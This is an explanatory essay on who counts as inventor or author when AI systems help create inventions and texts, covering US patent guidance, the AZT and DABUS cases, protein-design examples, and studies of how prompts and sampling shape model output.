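The Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a natural person can be an inventor on a US patent. The court did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) required a person to contribute significantly to the invention. The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and now asks whether the person conceived the invention.

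### Why the same prompt can count differently

Unlike copyright, a patent protects an idea if it is specific enough to be an invention. Suppose an engineer thinks of a door hinge with a spiral groove in its pin, which makes the door swing shut under its own weight. She explains this to a chatbot and asks it to write up the design. If the hinge is new, she is its inventor, because she thought of the groove. The chatbot wrote every sentence, so under the Copyright Office's test she has no copyright in the wording, but that doesn't affect the patent.

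Now suppose she asks only for a hinge that shuts by itself, and the model suggests the groove. She then describes the hinge in her own words. She owns the copyright in her description, but her claim to be the inventor is doubtful.

Under patent law, an inventor must have thought of every feature in the claim. A request that describes only the desired result, such as "a hinge that shuts by itself", leaves those features to someone or something else. Asking for "a colder second paragraph" similarly describes only a goal. Patent law is therefore not simply more lenient than copyright law toward people who write prompts.

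### AZT and the mental part of inventing

In late 1984 the drug company Burroughs Wellcome was testing compounds on two mouse viruses to find a treatment for AIDS. One of the compounds, AZT, was already known, and chemists could already make it. It worked well against the mouse viruses, and by 6 February 1985 the company had drafted a patent application for using it to treat people with HIV.

The company did not yet know whether AZT worked against HIV itself. Two days before finishing the draft, it had sent a sample, labelled only "Compound S", to Samuel Broder at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Broder's laboratory could test drugs against live HIV in human T-cells, the white blood cells that the virus destroys. His colleague Mitsuya ran the test, and Broder telephoned on 20 February to report that the compound was active.

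Years later, two generic drug makers, Barr and Novopharm, wanted to sell AZT. They argued that the NIH scientists were joint inventors because, until the test, the company had only hoped that AZT would work. Barr also had a licence from the government, which Barr said owned the NIH scientists' share of the patents.

The Federal Circuit's *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994) rejected this argument for five of the company's six patents. The judges asked whether, before the NIH test, the idea was so clear that "only ordinary skill would be necessary to reduce the invention to practice", and concluded that it was. The draft gave AZT's structure and explained how to prepare it as a medicine and give it to patients, at doses that matched those the government later approved. The NIH test was brief and confirmed what the draft already contained. Ordinary clinical trials followed,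 rather than a long period of changing the idea and trying again.

Barr and Novopharm argued that conception requires a reasonable expectation of success, at least in an unpredictable science. The Federal Circuit replied that an inventor's belief that the invention will work is irrelevant to conception. Finding out that it works is part of reduction to practice, so a guess can count as conception if it is specific.

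Skill in testing didn't make the NIH scientists inventors either, because they were confirming somebody else's idea. The court ruled this way even though it accepted that they were more than a "pair of hands" and that very few other people could have interpreted the results.

The Federal Circuit treated the sixth patent differently and sent it back to the trial court. That patent claimed a method of raising a patient's T-cell count with AZT, an effect the draft application never mentioned. Burroughs Wellcome argued that the effect was an obvious result of treating HIV. Novopharm pointed to suramin, an earlier drug that had shown some activity against the virus without a matching recovery in T-cells. The court said the named inventors must have "actually had in their minds" the idea they claimed, and it was not enough that a skilled person could have thought of it.

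Judge Lourie dissented on this point. He thought the distinction made as little sense as calling it one invention to give aspirin to a person in pain and another to trigger the drug's pain-relieving mechanism. His objection has some force for AZT. But the majority's rule matters for AI-assisted inventions, because a model may add a feature that its user would have found obvious but never considered.

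To conceive a new molecule, an inventor must know its structure and a working method of making it. In two earlier cases about human genes, *Amgen* and *Fiers*, researchers knew which protein the gene encoded but not the gene's sequence. The courts found no conception until experiments revealed the sequence. AZT was an easier case because its structure was already known, and the company's invention was a use for it.

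### February 2024: a significant contribution

When several people work on an invention, courts use the Pannu factors, named after *Pannu v. Iolab Corp.* (1998), to decide which of them are joint inventors. A joint inventor must satisfy all three factors. The person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice, the contribution must be more than minor in quality compared with the invention as a whole, and the person must do more than tell the real inventors what specialists in the field already know.

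The USPTO applied this test in 2024 to a single person working with an AI system. It accepted that a system might do things that would make a human being an inventor, so it needed some way of deciding whether the person had done enough as well. It offered five principles:

1. Using an AI system doesn't stop a person from being an inventor, if the person contributes significantly.
2. Recognizing a problem, or having a general goal or research plan, is not conception. Someone who only puts a problem to an AI system may not be an inventor of what comes back, but constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be a significant contribution.
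3. Making the invention, or recognizing the worth of the output, is not necessarily enough. A person who adds something significant to the output may be an inventor, and in certain situations so may someone who carries out a successful experiment with it.
4. A person who designs, builds or trains an AI system with a specific problem in view, to draw out a particular solution, may be an inventor.
5. Owning or overseeing an AI system does not make someone an inventor of what it produces.

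The Office also published two worked examples, one about a transaxle for a remote-controlled car and one about a compound for treating cancer. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2024), both show that people who use AI can be inventors if they make a significant contribution and recognize and appreciate the invention.

Under the five principles, a hobbyist who asks a model to design a transaxle (an axle and gearbox in one unit) and builds exactly what it returns is probably not an inventor. She probably becomes one if she finds that the gears slip and works out a new way to hold them in place. The fourth principle could help a chemist who trained a model specifically to find molecules that fit one receptor on a tumour qualify as an inventor of the resulting cancer compound, even if someone else later typed the request.

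An examiner had to apply the test to each claim separately. If a lone inventor contributed significantly to nine claims and the model supplied everything in the tenth, the examiner was supposed to reject the tenth. The applicant couldn't overcome that rejection by correcting the list of inventors, because there was no other person to add. The Office wanted to avoid "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity".

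The weakness of this approach is that courts use the Pannu factors to divide credit among people. The third factor requires a person to do more than explain well-known concepts to the "real inventor", but someone working alone with a model has nobody to explain them to. The Office said it "follows" that a lone user must satisfy the factors, but the joint-inventor cases hadn't decided that.

### November 2025: conception alone

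The USPTO rescinded all of its earlier guidance because an AI system is not a person and can't be a joint inventor, so there is no joint inventorship to analyse when only one person worked on the invention. The Office treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, computer software and research databases, even though they may provide services and "generate ideas". The same test of conception applies whether or not the inventor used an AI system.

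Examiners presume that the people named as inventors on an application are the true inventors. An applicant who leaves the AI system off the form may therefore get a patent without anyone asking what the system did. If the patent owner later sues a competitor, the competitor has a much stronger reason to ask. The 2024 guidance said it did not have the force of law, and a court deciding such a case would start from *Burroughs Wellcome* rather than either guidance document.

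If several people use AI together, the Pannu factors still determine which of them are joint inventors. If one chemist thinks of half of a new molecule and a model supplies the rest, then on a strict reading she does not qualify as an inventor because she did not conceive the whole molecule. Yet two chemists who each think of a quarter of it might both satisfy the Pannu factors, although the model still contributed half. A court could avoid this odd result by also asking whether the people together conceived the entire invention, but the guidance doesn't explicitly require this.

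### Stricter or emptier

The 2025 test can look either stricter than the old one or almost empty, depending on what it means to conceive an invention.

The test is stricter if the person must be the source of the whole idea. A chemist who thought of half the molecule had a good chance of qualifying as an inventor in 2024, when a significant contribution was enough. Under a strict conception test, she has no chance if the claim also includes the half that the model thought of, however important her own half was.

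If a person only has to end up with the whole idea in mind, the conception test excludes few people other than those who don't understand what they are claiming. Once a chemist has read a model's answer proposing a molecule, she knows every feature of the molecule and can describe it precisely. If the method of making it is routine, she needs only ordinary skill to produce it. The same is true of someone who typed a single line and read the reply carefully.

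The USPTO's language supports both readings. It defines conception as the "formation" of an idea in the inventor's mind, which suggests the idea has to start there. But it then asks whether the person "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", and a person could gain that knowledge by reading the AI's output carefully. *Burroughs Wellcome* doesn't settle the question, because the idea of using AZT against HIV began with the company's scientists, so the court didn't have to distinguish forming an idea from possessing it.

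The Office probably intended the generous reading, since it expects AI systems to generate ideas without affecting the inventor's position. But it describes these systems as tools of "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention", and the test has to determine whether there is such a person.

### When the model supplies the whole solution

Even before the first guidance, patent practitioners disagreed about how often this would happen. The American Intellectual Property Law Association told the Office that people still supplied the core inventive concepts and decisions. FICPI, an international federation of patent and trademark attorneys, thought AI was becoming able to make patentable contributions where the person had arguably only pointed it towards a problem. A model that returns a complete molecule from a one-sentence prompt fits FICPI's description much better.

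If the model were a colleague, the person who recognized the value of its answer would not normally be the inventor. In *In re VerHoef*, a case about a dog harness, VerHoef recognized the problem of connecting a cord to the dog's toes, but a woman named Lamb proposed the solution. Her proposal was a significant contribution, so he could not be the sole inventor. In *Solvay v. Honeywell*, the Federal Circuit held that deriving another's invention and appreciating it did not amount to conception. The USPTO relied on both decisions in 2024.

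The 2025 guidance relies instead on the rule that inventors may use the "services, ideas, and aid of others" without making those others co-inventors. It cites, among other authorities, the Supreme Court's decision about Samuel Morse's telegraph. The Court said that it made no difference whether an inventor got his information from books or from talking to scientists, and that taking good advice did not reduce Morse's merit.

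That rule is sound, but it concerns help with an invention. Morse's advisers gave him knowledge that he put to use, not a complete telegraph. In the longer quotation in the 2024 guidance, an inventor may use the ideas of others "in the process of perfecting" the invention. The later guidance omits those words, which make it clearer that the rule applies only to someone who already has a solution to perfect.

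Plant patents follow a similar rule. Congress allows a patent to anyone who "invents or discovers" and reproduces a new variety of plant, but the courts have held that the inventor must also have helped to create the plant, and that appreciating its uniqueness and reproducing it is not enough. Both guidance documents apply that rule to plants that people develop with AI. The general definition of an inventor also includes someone who "discovered" the invention, but a person relying on that word would have to explain why spotting a molecule in a model's output should count for more than spotting a tree in a field. They could argue that Congress wrote the plant statute separately and that the courts were interpreting its particular requirements.

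A person who recognizes an invention has a better argument. Under American law an "unrecognized accidental creation" is not a conception, so someone has to appreciate what they have before there is an invention. If a model produces ten thousand molecules with no indication of which ones matter, the first person to see that one could stop a particular infection has added the idea that makes it useful. The person has much less to add if the output is a single molecule with an explanation that it stops that infection. The third principle of the 2024 guidance made roughly this distinction, giving recognition the least weight when the output's properties and use would be apparent to an ordinary specialist.

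### Invention by experiment

A scientist might also rely on the doctrine of simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. It covers inventions that nobody can fully conceive until an experiment succeeds, so the complete idea and the working invention come at the same time. For example, a team trying to isolate a gene might learn its sequence only when the experiment works.

The Federal Circuit kept this doctrine narrow in *Burroughs Wellcome*. It applies only when the idea is incomplete, for example because repeated failures keep changing it, and not merely because the field is unpredictable. Judge Lourie thought even this went too far, since an experiment can show whether an idea works but can't make an earlier idea any less complete.

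The doctrine is of limited help to AI users because a model's answer is often complete on paper, with a structure and instructions for making it. A successful test of such an answer only confirms it, as the NIH test confirmed AZT. The experimenter has a better claim to inventorship when the first answer fails for unclear reasons and the experimenter has to work out what to change.

*Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020) is a useful comparison because it involved a search program. A researcher named Freeman used the program to find sequences related to a protein, PD-L1, and then ran experiments that identified several types of tumour carrying the protein. This work was enough to make him a joint inventor of a cancer treatment method. The program found the sequences, but his own experiments showed what PD-L1 was doing in tumours.

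### A protein that binds to its target

A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and one that binds to a particular target can sometimes become a drug. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes general-purpose models designing such proteins with reasoning and code. A laboratory made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 bound to the intended target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that specialized models had supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test.

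One target was IL-7Rα, part of a receptor on immune cells. The model proposed how a small protein might fit against it, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids. Three of the resulting designs bound to IL-7Rα, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

Suppose an immunologist asks such a model for "a small protein that binds IL-7Rα" and sends the resulting designs to a laboratory. Three of them bind the target, and she applies for a patent on their sequences.

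Under the 2024 guidance, she probably would not have qualified as an inventor. She presented a problem and did not construct the prompt to draw out a particular solution. Her idea that a protein that blocks IL-7Rα would be useful was only a research goal. She recognized the three successes, but only from the laboratory report. She could argue that she ran a successful experiment with the model's output, which the third principle allowed in certain situations. But the sequences were complete before the laboratory made them, so the experiment looks more like the NIH test than the search for an unknown gene.

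It doesn't help her that most designs failed and nobody knew in advance which would work. Under *Burroughs Wellcome*, a definite idea counts as a conception whether or not its inventor expects it to succeed. A person who had thought up all the designs would have conceived the three that worked before anyone tested them.

She has a better chance under the 2025 test if possessing the idea is enough. She has read the three sequences and knows every amino acid in them, and making a protein from its sequence is routine laboratory work that takes only ordinary skill. If she has to be the source of the idea, she loses as clearly as before, because she had only a goal until the model replied.

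A second immunologist does more. He chooses the patch of the receptor to cover and asks the model for two rigid coils joined at a sharp angle. Users can describe a design's shape and the placement of its parts in ordinary language. When the first designs fail, he suspects a loose loop is getting in the way and tells the model how to replace it, and the next round binds.

He would have had a strong case in 2024, because he built his prompts around a particular solution and changed the design after a failure. His case is weak under a strict reading of the 2025 test, because his claim lists a sequence he never thought of. *Amgen* supports that reading, since the researchers in that case also knew a good deal about the molecule they wanted, and that was not enough for conception. Claiming every protein that covers the same patch wouldn't easily solve his problem, because *Amgen* also held that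 people don't conceive a molecule by describing only what it does. The stricter reading would therefore refuse both immunologists and the looser one would accept both, so only the 2024 test clearly distinguishes between them.

The wording of the claims could still change the result. If either immunologist claims a protein that binds its target with at least a stated strength, that strength becomes part of the invention. In *Hitzeman v. Rutter*, an inventor's hope that altered yeast would produce particles of a certain size did not count as conceiving of particles that size. The immunologist may therefore have no complete idea until the laboratory measures the strength. This helps establish when conception happened, but doesn't by itself show that the immunologist, rather than the model, supplied the rest of the idea.

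A person has a better chance of qualifying as the inventor of a new use. Burroughs Wellcome did not need to have invented AZT to patent its use against HIV, because its scientists thought of that use. If the first immunologist realizes that one of the three proteins could treat a disease that was not in the model's output, and works out how to give it to patients, she may well be the inventor of that treatment under either guidance. She would still have no good claim to have invented the protein itself under the 2024 test.

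### When the system makes every design decision

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a harder version of the protein example. Researchers at Anthropic chose 16 targets and gave Claude, the company's AI model, a prompt of about 16,000 words on how to run a design project. The prompt did not specify where on any target to bind or provide any sequences. Over one or two days, Claude chose where each protein should attach, ran the design software and ranked its best 30 candidates for each target. Outside laboratories then tested the designs, and 354 of the 1,320 with usable measurements bound their targets.

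The length of the prompt matters little in patent law. About two thirds of the prompt covers matters such as budgets, supervising other agents and reporting results. The rest is expert knowledge about designing binders in general. Under the 2024 principles, this knowledge would probably count as a research plan, because it was not meant to draw out a particular solution for any one target. For the same reason, the fourth principle, which covers people who build a system for a specific problem, doesn't fit well.

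The laboratories received the sequences in shuffled order and were not told which model had designed them or how it had ranked them, much as the NIH had received AZT under the name Compound S. In *Burroughs Wellcome*, the people who had conceived the invention got the benefit of the testing. Here the researchers first had the sequences when Claude delivered them, so they can claim that benefit only if receiving and understanding a finished design counts as conception. The paper lists "Claude Science" as its first author. A journal or a company may allow that, but a US patent examiner would reject every claim in an application that named it as an inventor.

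## The DABUS cases: can an AI system be named as inventor?

Since 2018, Stephen Thaler has been filing patent applications that name as inventor DABUS, an AI system he also listed as an author in India. Almost every court and patent office that has ruled on them has refused to accept a machine as an inventor. Courts in Germany and Switzerland also refused but then allowed Thaler to name himself, which makes their rulings more useful than the other refusals to someone who invents with a model's help.

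### What Thaler filed

In October and November 2018 Thaler applied for two UK patents, one for a food or drink container and one for a light beacon that attracts attention in an emergency. The container's wall has a fractal profile, with matching bulges and hollows on its inner and outer surfaces, according to the claim quoted in the German Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024).

Ryan Abbott, a professor at the University of Surrey, led the team behind the filings, called the Artificial Inventor Project. The University of Surrey's *World first patent applications filed for inventions generated solely by artificial intelligence* describes DABUS as a system of many neural networks that generate ideas by altering their interconnections. A second system of networks reinforces the ideas it predicts will be new and important. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent* explains that the team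 filed first in Britain because the British patent office can examine an invention's novelty before dealing with formalities such as the inventor's name.

Thaler told the UK office that he was not the inventor and claimed the patents "by ownership of the creativity machine DABUS". The High Court of England and Wales quotes his explanation in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). He accepted that a person might sometimes qualify as the inventor of a machine's output by writing a program to solve a particular problem, choosing its data skilfully or recognizing an invention in what it produces. But he said none of this had happened here, because he had not built DABUS for any particular problem, and it had received only general training in the field and had itself identified the idea as new and important.

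Thaler denied that any human had contributed to the inventions, so his case clearly tested whether a machine can be an inventor. For the same reason, it is a poor guide for people who do contribute something.

### The case for naming the machine

Abbott and his colleagues first argue that naming a human as the inventor of either product would be dishonest, because they think DABUS would have been the sole inventor of both if it had been a person. Thaler argued in Japan that requiring a human name would lead more applicants to name people who had invented nothing.

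British procedure partly supports this argument. Counsel for the patent office told the UK Supreme Court that nobody would have objected if Thaler had named himself as inventor. The office does not investigate whether the named person made the invention, or even whether that person exists. Thaler later complained that the office was treating him worse than an applicant who did not disclose using AI. The High Court judge agreed that such an applicant would have faced no objection, and suggested that lawmakers might consider requiring applicants to identify AI-generated inventions. This requirement would address the dishonesty without allowing a machine to be named as inventor.

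The second argument is about incentives for the people who build and run inventive systems. Thaler told the Japanese court that refusing patents would reduce the incentive to create inventions with AI and would lead owners to keep the results secret instead of disclosing them publicly in patent applications.

The worry about secrecy is realistic. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarizes advice from the American law firm Nixon Peabody that companies should consider trade secrecy when an invention has no clear human inventor. This advice matters more for a manufacturing process than for a food container, which a competitor can buy and measure.

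Incentives and disclosure both depend on someone being able to get a patent, but neither strictly requires DABUS to be the inventor. A rule that gave the patent directly to the system's owner or user would serve both equally well.

Japan's Intellectual Property High Court (2025) also saw a danger in granting such patents too freely. It cited a government committee's 2016 warning that the people who control AI systems might monopolize vast amounts of information, until machines had already created anything a human could think of. The court considered this a matter for legislators, who would also have to decide whether a machine's invention deserves the usual twenty years of protection.

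### Why the courts refused

Most of the refusals rest on the wording of patent statutes. In *Thaler v. Vidal*, the Federal Circuit relied on the plain text of the US Patent Act, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2022). The Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court took this to mean a human being. Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision* reports that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that Thaler's copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, later followed the same pattern.

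The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously in December 2023 that an inventor must be a natural person and that "DABUS is not a person at all" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2023). Thaler also lost on a second ground, which may matter more to companies. British law grants patents only to inventors, to people who already had a legal right to the invention when it was made, and to their successors. Owning the machine did not put Thaler in any of these groups, so he would have had no right to the patents even if DABUS could have been an inventor.

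The European Patent Office refused Thaler's applications after a hearing in November 2019. According to IPWatchdog, the office considered that understanding an inventor to be a natural person appeared to be an international standard. Its Legal Board of Appeal reached the same conclusion in December 2021 (case J 8/20), based on the articles of the European Patent Convention that give the inventor the right to a patent and require an application to name the inventor.

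Thaler argued that Japanese law was more open than British law because it does not expressly reserve the initial right to a patent for the inventor. The Intellectual Property High Court disagreed. Japanese patent documents must give the inventor's *shimei*, a word for a human being's full name, while an applicant can instead give a *meishō*, the name of a company. The right to obtain a patent also arises only when a natural person invents something, even if an employer then owns that right.

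Thaler also argued from property law. Under Japan's Civil Code, the owner of a thing is entitled to its "fruits", which include products obtained from using it. The court rejected this argument because an AI system is not a tangible thing and the right to a patent is not a fruit.

The Japanese court held that, under Japan's present law, nobody can patent an invention that an AI system made autonomously, whereas the UK Supreme Court said that its case did not concern that wider question. According to SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software law, Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal on 4 March 2026, which made the Japanese judgment final.

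One of Thaler's two early successes was in Australia, where a single judge accepted DABUS as an inventor. The Full Federal Court soon overturned that ruling, as IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) recounts. Managing IP's *Australia’s top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling* reports that the country's highest court then ended the case.

South Africa granted a patent for the container with DABUS named as its inventor, which a commentary on Mondaq attributes to the lack of substantive examination there. The grant therefore shows only that an application naming a machine met the formal requirements, not that anyone considered and accepted the arguments for a machine inventor.

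The question was still unsettled in Canada when Thaler appealed in December 2025. The Canadian patent office had refused his application that June, and another Mondaq commentary reports that the appeal board called a machine inventor a "radical departure" from what the legislation intended. According to the commentary, a Federal Court ruling was expected in 2026.

### Four wordings in Germany

The German Federal Court of Justice considered four ways of describing how the container came about. Thaler listed them in order of preference:

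1. DABUS is the inventor, care of Stephen Thaler.
2. The application needs no inventor.
3. Thaler is the inventor, but the description adds that DABUS created the invention.
4. Thaler is the inventor, and he prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

On 11 June 2024, the court rejected the first three and accepted the fourth. A machine can't be an inventor because an inventor acquires rights, including the right to the patent and a personal right to recognition. The law also requires the applicant to name an inventor, so Thaler could not leave the space blank.

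The third and fourth wordings differ by only a few words, but the court thought they described different relationships between Thaler and DABUS. The third leaves unclear whether DABUS was Thaler's tool or the real inventor. The fourth describes DABUS as a means that Thaler used, so it clearly identifies him as the inventor.

This distinction helps explain why Thaler failed in London with what looks like the same idea. Two days after the UK Supreme Court's ruling, he filed a form naming himself as inventor in a related application. But he added that DABUS had conceived the inventions "autonomously", and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". This wording was much closer to the third German version than to the fourth. In September 2025 the High Court held that his claim to be the inventor was "obviously defective".

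Thaler then argued that an inventor is whoever causes something new to be made, even through a computer program. Indian copyright law has a similar rule for computer-generated works. The High Court of England and Wales refused permission to appeal in November 2025 because it saw no real prospect that the argument would succeed.

### The contribution German law requires

The German court held that a person can be the inventor of something found with AI's help if their contribution "significantly influenced the overall success". The contribution doesn't have to be inventive by itself, and a court should not examine the patent claim feature by feature to see which were already known. The court excluded only contributions that made no significant difference to the solution or were made on another person's instructions. An applicant can therefore name a human inventor even if they believe the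 AI system did most of the work.

The difference between German law and the American conception test matters most to someone like the second immunologist, who steered a model's protein design but never thought of the amino-acid sequence himself. He is not the inventor under a strict conception test, but he almost certainly is in Germany, because his choices influenced the design that worked.

The first immunologist, who asked only for a protein that binds the target, is a harder case. The patent attorney Malte Köllner told JUVE Patent that someone who gives an AI system a suitable problem can be named as inventor if the system solves it. This is sound practical advice, because the German patent office does not normally check whether the named inventor is the right one. But the court did not go that far. It left open whether a person can qualify as inventor by starting the search, training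 the system, selecting from its results, or merely making or owning the system.

The German test is closer to the USPTO's withdrawn 2024 guidance, since it also applies the law on joint inventors to one person working with a machine. The German court saw no difficulty with this. It only had to find at least one person who had contributed enough, and did not have to assign the rest of the work to anybody.

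The court was confident that such a person would always exist because, as far as scientists knew, no system searched for inventions without any human preparation or influence. Somebody does have to build a model and switch it on. But the people who built a commercial chatbot may have contributed much more than the applicant who typed one sentence into it, so human influence somewhere in the process doesn't show that the applicant supplied it. Finnegan, another law firm, questions whether the ruling will last if systems eventually search without human preparation.

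Few people may be able to test the German standard. Someone who believes they are the true inventor can demand the rights from the applicant, but DABUS can't. If only one person worked with the machine, there may be no rival claimant to object. Thaler raised a similar problem in Japan, where the court replied that a company accused of infringement could still argue that the patent was invalid.

Switzerland has taken a similar position, but its test is more definite. A person qualifies as an inventor if they contribute substantially to the AI system's processing of data, recognize the result as a patentable invention and apply for the patent, according to the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025). According to the law firm Lenz & Staehelin, the Swiss patent office had considered mere ownership insufficient, but the court accepted Thaler as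 the inventor because he had trained DABUS, given it data and recognized its output as an invention. This is a little surprising, because he had told the British office that the machine recognized the invention itself.

### What Thaler's story left undecided

Nobody investigated whether DABUS invented the container and the beacon by itself. The UK Supreme Court emphasized that it had taken Thaler's account as true, and the parties in the Japanese case did not dispute it. The rulings are therefore not evidence that a machine was inventing without human help in 2018.

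The DABUS cases also give little guidance on how much a person must do to qualify as an inventor. The UK Supreme Court said that if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool", the result "might well have been different". Thaler later suggested that training, running or owning the system, or being the first to appreciate its output, might be enough, but the High Court declined to decide.

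It is also unclear whether AI makes it harder to show that an invention is not obvious, a question the German court left open. The court said that the inventor's own thinking is irrelevant to obviousness, which depends on what a skilled person would have found obvious from earlier knowledge. An invention therefore doesn't become obvious merely because a model found it in seconds. But the skilled person may come to be someone with the same model, who could find many more solutions obvious.

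### Filing in more than one country

An invention must be new on the date that counts for the application. Someone who files in one country generally has a year to file in others and claim priority, which means keeping the first filing date. Without priority, anything published between the two filings can count against the later application.

Thaler's British case shows how losing an early date can put an application at risk. A later application lost its 2018 date because it depended for that date on an earlier one, which had lapsed because it named no valid inventor. The earlier application had already been published, so the official who heard the case thought it highly likely that Thaler's own publication would defeat the later application for lack of novelty.

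Differences between countries' inventor rules create a similar risk. The USPTO accepts a priority claim only if the American and foreign applications share at least one human inventor. An application that names only DABUS, like the one in South Africa, can't support an American priority claim. If a foreign application names both a person and an AI system, the applicant can keep the foreign filing date by naming only the person in the American application.

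A German application that names only a human being meets this requirement, but it may cause problems when the applicant files abroad. Suppose the first immunologist files in Germany under her own name and then claims priority in the United States. The names match, so she can keep the German filing date, but an American court could still decide that she did not conceive the protein. If her lawyers instead conclude that only a colleague conceived it, and name only the colleague in the American application, the two applications share no inventor and the American one loses the German date. Naming both in Germany would avoid this if both contributed enough under German law, so a team that plans to file abroad should work out who meets each country's test before it files anywhere.

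## Whether a prompt determines the text

The U.S. Copyright Office's position on prompts depends on the factual claim that a prompt does not control the expressive elements of an AI system's output. If that claim is wrong, much of the legal case against Jason Allen and other prompters fails. The Office tested the claim mainly on pictures. For text, the best evidence comes from computer scientists, most of whom were not studying copyright.

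### Sampling and temperature

Engineers use the word sampling for the step in which the software picks the next token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the likeliest tokens. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

adjusted probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose that after "the ferry left the" a model gives "dock" a probability of 60 per cent, "pier" 30 and "harbour" 10. At a temperature of 1, these figures stay the same. At 0.5, "dock" rises to about 78 per cent, and at 2 it falls to about 47. The formula doesn't work at zero, so the software always takes the most likely token, which here is "dock".

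Even at temperature zero, the same prompt may not produce the same story every time, although in theory it should. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that the hardware does many calculations in parallel and handles requests in batches, which can change the result slightly.

Even if the output did repeat perfectly, the person who wrote the prompt would not have written the text, just as someone who presses B7 on a jukebox hears the same song every time without having written it. The person who prompted version 1 of the ferry story could run the one-line prompt a thousand times and get the same 600 words each time, but would have chosen none of them. The model ranked "dock" above "pier", and the temperature setting only made the software always take the top-ranked word.

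Some image generators let users repeat a result by setting a "seed", a number that determines the random starting point. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that Midjourney users who repeat both the prompt and the seed get nearly identical pictures. But a user who types the seed 123 can't predict what picture it will produce.

The Office also treats variation in output as a sign that the user lacks control, an inference that needs some care. Two pianists never play a sonata in exactly the same way, yet the composer determined the notes. When one prompt gives different results, the user's control should be judged by which features change and which stay the same.

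### Twelve owl pitchers

The U.S. Copyright Office gave several examples in its brief against Allen. From the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", Midjourney made twelve pictures of green ceramic jugs shaped like owls, with different shapes, shades of green and eyes. Another prompt asked for a happy white bunny with low ears in front of a rainbow. Several of the bunnies had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one didn't look happy. A longer prompt described Raya, an elderly woman who appears as a hologram inside a Star Trek spaceship. Midjourney produced a woman who wasn't elderly, in a generic science-fiction setting.

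The Office had similar results with its own prompt for a cat reading the newspaper. The picture left out the "highly detailed wood" the Office had requested, and the same prompt later produced a very different cat. Midjourney's documentation warned users that "anything you leave out will be randomized" and that a request for a party with no cake would probably produce a cake. It recommended short, simple sentences.

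These examples combine two problems. Midjourney did not follow some instructions, such as the one for the bunny's low ears, and it filled in details that nobody had mentioned, such as the owl's eyes. A better model would get the ears right, but any model or human potter that makes an owl-shaped jug has to give it some kind of eyes, so a three-word prompt will leave most of the picture open however good the technology becomes.

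The Office's position is therefore well supported for short prompts. It has less evidence about long ones, because Midjourney discouraged them and Allen did not disclose his.

### What carries over to text

The warning about cake concerns an image generator that, according to its maker, did not understand grammar as people do. Current language models can work from very long instructions, such as the 16,000-word prompt for Claude's protein designs. But a model can follow a long prompt faithfully and still make the main design decisions, as Claude did in that project, so a prompt's length is a poor guide to how much of the output it determines.

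Text also differs from pictures in a way that weakens the prompter's claim to authorship. The U.S. Copyright Office argues that a written description of a complex image will always miss something important. A written prompt can specify a text completely, because the writer can type the exact words they want. Someone who leaves the wording to a language model therefore can't argue that a prompt was unable to specify it.

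The Kernochan Center argued to the U.S. Copyright Office that one prompt can produce any number of outputs, so giving its writer copyright in all of them comes close to protecting a method, which the Copyright Act forbids. The argument applies equally to text, where the method would be a way of making stories. It is strong against a claim to the wording, which changes from run to run, but weaker against a claim to a plot that the prompt sets out in detail and every run reproduces. A novelist's copyright can likewise cover retellings that nobody has written yet.

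People who build products with language models think of a prompt as having a range of outputs. Participants in the study *Beyond One Output* (2026) often generated five to ten answers to gauge that range. They didn't expect consistent answers to be identical, because the variation they could accept depended on what mattered in the task.

### The river that nobody asked for

A language model's answers to the same prompt can vary little. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. It measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and comparing the lists. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to a single request had an average similarity above 0.8, while unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models' answers also overlapped. When asked for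 a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models in the Qwen family wrote the same nine words.

Two answers with a similarity score of 0.8 don't necessarily share 80 per cent of their words, and they may not even share an idea. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8 even though they expressed different ideas. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is probably some real repetition, but less than the headline figure suggests.

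Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, to "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river. This is an extreme case, since time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. But it shows why getting the same result repeatedly doesn't mean the user controlled it. A user could run the prompt ten times, get a river eight times, and conclude that the prompt had determined it. Yet the prompt doesn't mention a river; the models supplied it, presumably because people have compared time to a river so often.

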